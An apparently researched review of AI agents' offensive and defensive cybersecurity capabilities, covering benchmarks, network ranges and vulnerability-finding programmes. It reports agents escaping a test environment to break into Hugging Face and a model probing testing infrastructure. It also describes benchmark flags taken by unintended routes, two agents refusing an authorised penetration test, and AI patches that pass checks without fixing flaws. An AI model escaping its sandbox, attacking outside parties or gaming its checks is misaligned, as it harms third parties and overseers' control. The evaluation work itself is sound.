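A model with a true success rate below 78 percent would therefore win all 12 runs less than 5 percent of the time, so 78 percent is the lower bound at 95 percent confidence. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the bound is 76 percent, or 66 percent if the interrupted run counts as a failure. These bounds apply only to further runs on the same range. AISI tested a single network, so the results can't show what share of well-secured networks the models could take over.

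AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. It had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up writeups. Public security material could reach them only through training and the tools already on their machine, and the results don't show how much it helped.

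A mistake in the router's settings made the network less secure than AISI had intended. The agents could make their traffic look as if it came from inside, and so reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI compares this to "assumed compromise", a kind of test that begins after an attacker has gained a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from within, but weak evidence that they can get into one. The next version of the range will test the two abilities separately.

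Other conditions favoured the agents. OpenAI's safeguards were off. AISI had disabled a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they worked badly on its simulated machines. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the software lacked any fixes released from September onwards. Most importantly, no security staff were watching. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which makes the comparison with a real company harder to judge, because a larger network has more places to get lost but also more mistakes to exploit.

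AISI treats the results as a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. It also thinks they support OpenAI's own rating of the models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Irregular's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result. Much of Irregular's testing was on current commercial software and devices, where the model often had to find an unknown flaw in the product itself. An intruder can get into a network of sound products if the company has connected or configured them badly. Zero Energy was more secure than most test networks, but "hardened" is a generous description given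 the router mistake and missing protections.

### Agents and professionals on the same live network

None of these ranges shows how a human expert would have done under the same conditions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the only trial to make this comparison on a large working network. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. AI agents worked on the same networks with the same starting machine. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only what the agents found in their first ten hours.

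The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this trial, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. The researchers ran one version with only GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Each valid finding's score was the sum of its points for severity, from 1 for a minor weakness to 8 for a critical one, and its points for complexity. The complexity points combined how hard the flaw was to find with how hard it was to exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it gained no exploitation points and instead lost a fifth of their value.

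| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring rules, which involve a good deal of judgement. ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. The top professional had a head start, having studied the public part of the network before receiving the test machine. With ten people and a handful of agent runs, the trial was too small for statistical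 tests.

ARTEMIS made false reports at a much higher rate than the professionals did. Two of the professionals' 71 findings were invalid, compared with two of 11 from the mixed version and five of 11 from the GPT-5 version. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a server's reply for a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Someone looking at the page in a browser would have seen this at once. Penetration-testing clients have to check every report, so false ones take up their staff's time.

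ARTEMIS worked entirely through text commands, so it missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. In one case, working through text helped: both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could exploit these flaws but had failed to notice them, much as a less experienced tester might.

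The scaffold made a large difference on the university network and almost none on CTF challenges. On Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6 percent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent with the simpler CyAgent scaffold. On the network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Two other agent systems, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used some of the same models without refusals.

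Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional. That was the GPT-5 version, which did better than only five of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them. However, all the models in this trial are now more than a year old, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour.

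The university's network was real, but its IT department knew about the trial and let through suspicious activity that it would normally have blocked.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark of cyber skills left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had no warning of a test. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day in a tool on OpenAI's side. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by ITPro. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, according to Axios'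 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

This is stronger evidence that agents can get through a real company's defences than any test on a simulated network, because Hugging Face had not agreed to ignore the attack. It is poor evidence of how often they can, because nobody planned it as a measurement and there is no count of attempts to calculate a success rate from. The effort was also on a different scale from that of a test in which one agent works within a fixed budget.

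Epoch AI reviewed earlier tests of the models' abilities. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, and Irregular had found that it could discover zero-days in widely used software. AISI had also described a model that received an impossible challenge by accident and tried to get into the testing infrastructure instead, which set off a security alert. An observer could reasonably have predicted from these results that the agents were able to do something like this, but would have had much less basis for predicting that they would do it to an outside company without being told to.

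GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model can therefore fail on a carefully secured range and still take part in a successful attack on a real company, at least alongside a stronger model and with enough computing power. Real networks have usually grown over many years without anyone reviewing every part of them.

Agents have needed far less skill in most other cases. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

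### What defenders would change

Retrying is riskier on a monitored network because each action could alert a defender. Suppose that each action has a 2 percent chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the intruder out. An agent that needs 32 actions has a 0.98^32, or about 52 percent, chance of staying undetected. If it needs three tries at every step, it takes 96 actions and the probability falls to 14 percent. On an undefended range, retrying only uses more tokens, and it makes long attack chains possible.

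Recent models have improved least at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, while success on the long scenarios more than doubled. Thoroughness has been enough to succeed on ranges without defenders, so progress there may overstate progress against a network with an alert security team. The difference depends on the defenders, because many companies have nobody watching on a Saturday night, and an agent that finishes in five hours could be done before anyone reads the alert.

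RAND recommended in June 2026 that testers add active defenders to their tests, because models were close to solving everything on passive networks. Its researchers also saw one model continue an attack that a different model had started, using the access already gained, which saved time and money. A defender who removes an intruder but leaves some of the intruder's work in place may therefore make the next attack cheaper.

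Attackers outside the laboratories mostly choose networks with weak defences. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers used widely available agent software, originally written for authorised security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. A week later, the Zero Energy results led the agency to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), which warns that the models' progress changes the risk for all organisations.

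## Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software

The attackers the NCSC described relied on weaknesses that were already public. Finding an unreported flaw is harder, and it is better evidence of skill because the flaw cannot have been described in the model's training data.

### The search loop

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers search a program for flaws. They put the program and its source code on an isolated machine without internet access, then give an AI agent a prompt of about one paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and hypothesizes how the program might go wrong.

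A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use, shows what such a hypothesis can look like. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice". If a file contains enough slices, one of them gets that number, and FFmpeg can mistake a position outside the picture for part of that slice.

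To test a hypothesis like this, the agent builds an input, such as a video file with a very large number of slices, and runs the program on it. If nothing happens, it can add code that prints what the program is doing, revise the hypothesis and try again. In this case the program writes outside its reserved memory and crashes, and the agent can report the flaw with the steps to reproduce it. The flaw dated from 2010, and both human reviewers and the tools that feed FFmpeg millions of malformed files had missed it.

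For a large project, the researchers first have the model rate from 1 to 5 how likely each file is to contain an interesting flaw. They then start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest rated. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue.

The cost of a single successful run understates the cost of finding a flaw, because most runs find little. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50. But Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed, and it spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, each cost about $500 on average.

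Finding and exploiting software flaws suits AI agents because a program can check the result. The tool AddressSanitizer stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, so running the program shows whether a claimed memory error reproduces. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports of such errors found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all were genuine.

If one in fifty of a model's hypotheses is right, an expert working without a checker has to read fifty reports to find one flaw, and will probably stop long before that. A checker lets the agent discard the other 49 itself. Wrong guesses then use only computing time, so anyone who can pay for more computing can have the model make more guesses, even though it guesses no better than before.

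### Where a crash can't settle the matter

AddressSanitizer would never flag the missing check in MeterDesk, the fictional billing portal, because the server runs its code as written and nothing crashes when it sends a customer someone else's bill. Security researchers call this a logic flaw. The code behaves differently from how its owners intended, so a tester has to know their intent to recognise the flaw.

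Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview is good at inferring what software is supposed to do. For example, it can infer that a login page should keep strangers out, and it found several ways to bypass login checks completely. But they say their near-perfect check doesn't work on such findings, so people have to do more of the work of confirming them.

Logic flaws and other errors that don't involve memory can make up most of a program's vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026, he counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl that year. Only 14 came from the kind of mistake that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. A memory checker would presumably have missed most of the other 67.

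A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is, because other defences may stop an attacker from going further. One way to find out is to try writing an exploit. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that looked harmless because a standard defence should have blocked any attack. Its exploit showed that none of the usual defences covered that code, and that anyone on the internet could take full control of an affected server. When nobody writes an exploit, people have to judge how severe a flaw is, and their judgements differ a good deal.

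### From Big Sleep to Project Glasswing

In late 2024, Google announced that an agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. Google's researchers had shown the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes, so it had a good hint about where to start.

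By early 2026 models were finding many flaws but could seldom exploit them. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in one version of Firefox, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times. They also ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets, all in software that people were using, while Opus 4.6 did so on none.

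Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. It did better when it was already logged in to a Linux machine as a user, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to gain full control.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found with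 Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's figure is the strongest evidence of the three because its developers had to agree that each problem was worth fixing.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of its findings. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2 percent) valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the projects' maintainers, including 3,225 that the firms had not reviewed, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. The 94.2 percent rate may not hold for the unreviewed findings, since Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious.

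In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic says that the volunteers who have to write the fixes are overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November maintainers had still patched only about 12 percent of the reported findings. The people best placed to judge the findings have therefore not yet endorsed most of them with a fix, though this is little evidence about whether the unpatched ones are real.

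Schneier also rejects the idea that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Mozilla's results compare it only with an older Anthropic model, so they can't be used to test his view. Results from curl give him some support. In May, a third party scanned curl with Mythos Preview and sent Stenberg five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that three were already described in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug, leaving a single vulnerability. By late June, curl had fixed 18 more. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, credits six of those to AISLE, a security company. Nobody has published how much effort went into each search, so these counts aren't a fair comparison of the tools, but they do show that one scan by a leading model can miss many flaws.

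### How many of the findings are vulnerabilities

On 5 November 2026, an automated Anthropic service sent curl's developers 45 reports of security vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as real bugs with no security consequences and three as not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

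Of the 45 reports, 91 percent described a real problem but only 11 percent described a vulnerability. Anthropic's 94.2 percent is more comparable to the first figure because it includes bugs that maintainers decline to fix, such as those outside what the project tries to protect against. Curl is a hard test, though, because experts have searched it for decades and its developers recently raised their bar for calling something a vulnerability.

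Severity ratings have a similar problem. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89 percent of 198 findings. By late May, reviewers had checked a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 valid, but rated only 1,094 of those (69 percent) high or critical.

Maintainers are even stricter about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the ledger. Maintainers know how people use their software, which a model reading the code has to guess.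 But they also have some reason to rate low, since every serious vulnerability means urgent work for them.

The reports still have value. Stenberg says that AI reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that his team now struggles with the large number of mostly accurate ones. The models are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, but he says human reporters are too.

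### ExploitGym: from known flaw to working exploit

Anthropic's counts are a poor basis for comparing its models with those of other companies, because Anthropic chose the targets and did much of the counting. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test of the second step, turning a flaw into an exploit. It contains 898 real flaws, all since patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code), and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

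The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to capture a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt to see whether the first one used the flaw it was given or got the flag an easier way. On 58 attempts that people had also judged, one of the two reviewing agents agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

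For the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program's data sits in memory so that an attacker can't predict its location. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Exploited the given flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
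| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The best model exploited 17 percent of the flaws when there were no defences and about 5 percent when there were. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score may not be achievable. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped, so low scores don't always reflect a lack of skill.

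A two-hour limit was too short for Mythos Preview. With six hours, it was still achieving new successes near the end, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within half an hour.

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the given flaw, and Mythos Preview captured 69 this way. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one. In a few cases it gave up on the given flaw and searched the program for another. The model may have read about some of these other flaws in old versions of the software, so they may not all be discoveries.

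These scores date from May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on ExploitGym tasks at the time, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

### FrontierCyber: current products with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests AI agents on the full process of finding and exploiting flaws in software and devices that people can buy or download today. The testers give the agent a goal they can verify, but they don't point it to a flaw or suggest how to reach the goal. Depending on the challenge, the agent has to find a new vulnerability or work out how to exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

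GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Irregular sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and the older model did about equally well on all three lower levels. Irregular's predictions were therefore a poor guide to which challenges would be difficult for these models, at least below the elite level. This makes the table weak evidence that models are advancing one level at a time and will reach elite next.

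Astra found several zero-days along the way. One was a memory error in a widely used open-source database, present even in the latest version. An attacker who could reach the database over a network could use the error to run commands on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which confines that code. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

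The third, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app that had permission to read text messages also change or delete them. It appears to be a logic flaw. The agent could still check its work mechanically, because the testers had set a concrete goal and it could see whether the message had changed. A clear goal can take the place of a crash as a sign of success, but someone has to think of the goal first, and an agent told only to look for flaws doesn't have one.

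Astra had a 100 percent success rate on Irregular's short, well-defined tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 percent for Sol. It still failed most of the medium and hard FrontierCyber challenges.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company has to add safeguards, the highest being "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out this level for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach it. The company released Astra two days later.

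A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention; or
- it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal, the condition that AISI's Zero Energy results bear on.

Those results came three months later, and the evidence OpenAI published in September mainly concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test that uses published V8 flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI also assembled 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these, Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it discovered during the test.

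The most important evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user administrator access.

OpenAI's definition calls for "many" systems, but the company describes only a browser and an operating system. It may have tested others. It is also unclear how much the experts helped. The threshold requires no human intervention, while OpenAI says only that Astra works without a person guiding each step, which is a lower standard. OpenAI had reason to be cautious after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a company deciding how much protection a model needs should probably assume the higher level of capability when the evidence is unclear.

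Irregular reports no success against fully hardened targets, which is harder to reconcile with this browser result than with Zero Energy. Irregular's browser exploit worked only with the sandbox off, while OpenAI reports a sandbox escape. The two companies may have used different browsers or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's experts may also have steered the model towards promising areas or given it more time. One success is enough to prove that Astra can sometimes break a hardened target, even though it did not do so in Irregular's attempts. Together, the results suggest that Astra can do this occasionally and in favourable circumstances, which is less than the first condition seems to require.

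### New research in cryptography

Producing new research is the most demanding meaning of "expert level", and the clearest case so far of a model doing so is in cryptography. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattices that an unreleased Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have based new ciphers on those problems. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

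The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between the running times that cryptographers consider fast and those they consider hopeless. If n is the size of the problem, a typical quasi-polynomial running time is

n^(log2 n)

For n = 1,024, this comes to 2^100 steps. An exponential algorithm taking 2^n steps would need 2^1024, and a polynomial one taking n^3 would need 2^30. These figures are illustrations, not running times for Anthropic's algorithm, but they show how such an algorithm can be a large theoretical advance and still be too slow to use against real systems.

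The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards the United States has adopted. It expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. NIST said a few days later that it remained confident in its standards.

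Claude's proofs passed Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line. Lean checks proofs roughly as AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, so in both cases a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail. But Lean can't determine whether a correct theorem matters, just as a crash doesn't show how serious a flaw is. A panel of people had to judge the importance of Anthropic's result.

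### New attacks or new combinations

It is less clear whether models have shown the same originality in attacking software. A flaw that nobody had noticed before can still belong to a type that textbooks have described for decades. Most of the findings that Anthropic has published so far are classified as familiar types, such as writing outside reserved memory or skipping a login check. This is weak evidence that the models have found nothing more original, because Anthropic has withheld the details of most of its findings until maintainers can fix the flaws.

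The best evidence of originality is a technique in an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a browser flaw from 2023. Known exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time, but the model's worked almost always. Seunghyun Lee, a Carnegie Mellon researcher and co-author of ExploitBench, studied the exploit and says that the model did this "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique" (quoted in Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

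Lee's account also weakens the case in one respect. He had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dropped it as too complicated. Two experts had already had the idea, and the model differed from them by carrying it out. Such persistence is valuable to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues warn that defences which work mainly by making an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because a model can keep working through tedious steps that would put people off.

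ExploitGym offers evidence for the other side. The methods that Wang and colleagues list for how agents got past the defences had mostly been published already, including known ways out of V8's sandbox. The agents' skill lay in choosing a method and adapting it to an unfamiliar flaw, which is ordinary work for an expert but not what the field's best researchers are remembered for.

Published flaws also help people find related ones. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and their fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" runs them through models to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes.

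## Defensive work

A vulnerability report protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the people running the software install it. MeterDesk can write a patch, but it can only ask the water utilities to install it. Defenders have to deal with every flaw an attacker might find, while an attacker needs only one that works. Defenders also have to keep the system running, so MeterDesk's developers can't protect customers' bills by blocking all access to them. An analyst who sees an administrator log in at 3 a.m. has to decide whether it is an intruder or an engineer on call.

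### How testers check a patch

To check a fix automatically, testers usually rebuild the program with the change, run the exploit to confirm that it now fails, and run the project's own tests to confirm that ordinary functions still work. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a real flaw much like MeterDesk's. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another organisation's project. One agent fixed this by adding a condition that limited the deletion command to the user's own organisation's projects. The exploit then failed and the tests for logins, registration and projects still passed.

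A bad patch can pass the same checks. Suppose an agent adds the missing access control to MeterDesk's billing page but not to the receipt download page. The exploit fails because it only reads bills, and the ordinary tests pass because none of them requests another user's receipt.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how often experts reject patches that pass automatic checks. They gave two agents 63 flaws from a US government competition, along with the inputs that triggered them. Experts reviewed every patch that passed the checks and rejected 20 of 53 (38 percent) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from a simpler agent.

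Some of these patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting a loop's iterations instead of fixing the error that made it endless. Others blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave edge pixels the wrong colour, which the library's tests didn't check. Another removed a crash but introduced a memory leak.

The simpler agent ran on a model from February 2025, and newer models probably do better. But the problem persisted in October 2026, when Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviewed a co-author of a more recent study of AI-written patches. A failure rate like the one in the title depends heavily on which models and flaws the researchers choose.

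### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 63 flaws came from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In August 2025, systems built by seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including curl. The organisers had written most of the flaws for the competition, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. A patch earned three to six points and an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two, with more points for faster submissions.

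DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent of the total, or 80 percent of those found). Older accounts give 77 and 61 percent because DARPA initially counted 70 planted flaws. These combined figures overstate what one system could do. Even the winner failed on every challenge from one Java project.

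The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. DARPA paid the finalists to keep working on important open-source software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task here means one success of any kind, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, which is more than three times as many as their scores allow. The $82,000 they spent on language models would cover about 540, which fits the scores, so the $152 probably leaves out the cost of computing. The full $359,000 comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, although the seven teams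 were largely repeating each other's work.

Team Atlanta scored almost 80 percent more than the runner-up in the final, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to the stability of their systems. One challenge produced about a terabyte of files and probably crashed two of the leading systems.

Experts or automatic checks rejected 16 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 percent of the runner-up's. Two other teams had more than two thirds of their patches rejected, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several exploits, run the patched program on random inputs for a few minutes, or have a model criticise the patch. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched. Four of those made the program run forever, which gives much less information about where the fault is than a crash does.

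### Finding, exploiting and fixing the same flaws

BountyBench tests AI agents on both attack and defence using the same software. It contains 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. In the Detect task, the agent must find a flaw without being told where it is and write an exploit that works on the current version but fails on a patched one. In the Exploit and Patch tasks, the agent starts with a description of the flaw. Each agent had three attempts at each task.

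| Model and scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the researchers' scaffold | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' scaffold | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The best Patch score was well above the best Exploit score, but this is only weak evidence that defence is easier. The same model scored 90 percent on Patch in a commercial coding tool and 35 percent in the researchers' scaffold, probably because the commercial tools are built for editing code. The researchers also concede that their checks can accept incomplete or damaging patches. If experts rejected 38 to 46 percent of the accepted patches, as they did with the competition flaws, the 90 percent would fall to between 49 and 56 percent. This is a rough estimate because the flaws in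 the two tests are quite different.

A defender has to find an unknown flaw before patching it. If the two tasks are independent, the best agent would do both about 11 percent of the time (0.125 × 0.90). In 2025, finding the flaw was the main limit for both attackers and defenders. Models have since become much better at finding flaws in real software, which has made checking and repairing them more important.

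### Why rare attacks make alerts unreliable

Detection has a difficulty that patching lacks, because nearly everything on a network is innocent. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99 percent of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. The probability that an alert is right is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

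or about 1 percent. Among a million events, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. For half its alerts to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, a hundredth of what it was. Catching the last malicious event would make almost no difference to that share.

Tests with equal numbers of real and false alerts hide this problem. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 50 real and 50 false alerts with 96 percent accuracy. It recognised all the real ones but also accepted 4 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 8 percent. On a different set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 was right 97 percent of the time but missed one of the five real attacks.

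An 8 percent false-alarm rate would be useless on raw events but could be useful for sorting alerts from another system. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8 percent of alerts related to AI tools were genuine risks between February and June 2026. Out of 1,000 such alerts, a model with Claude's error rates would pass on all 58 genuine ones and about 75 false ones, so analysts would read 133. However, 50 correct answers out of 50 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent, so the model might discard three of the genuine alerts.

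### Tests on logs

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models system logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. The models had to recognise attacks and trace particular activities, such as an intruder moving to another machine or copying data out. The researchers split long logs into 400-line chunks to fit the models' input.

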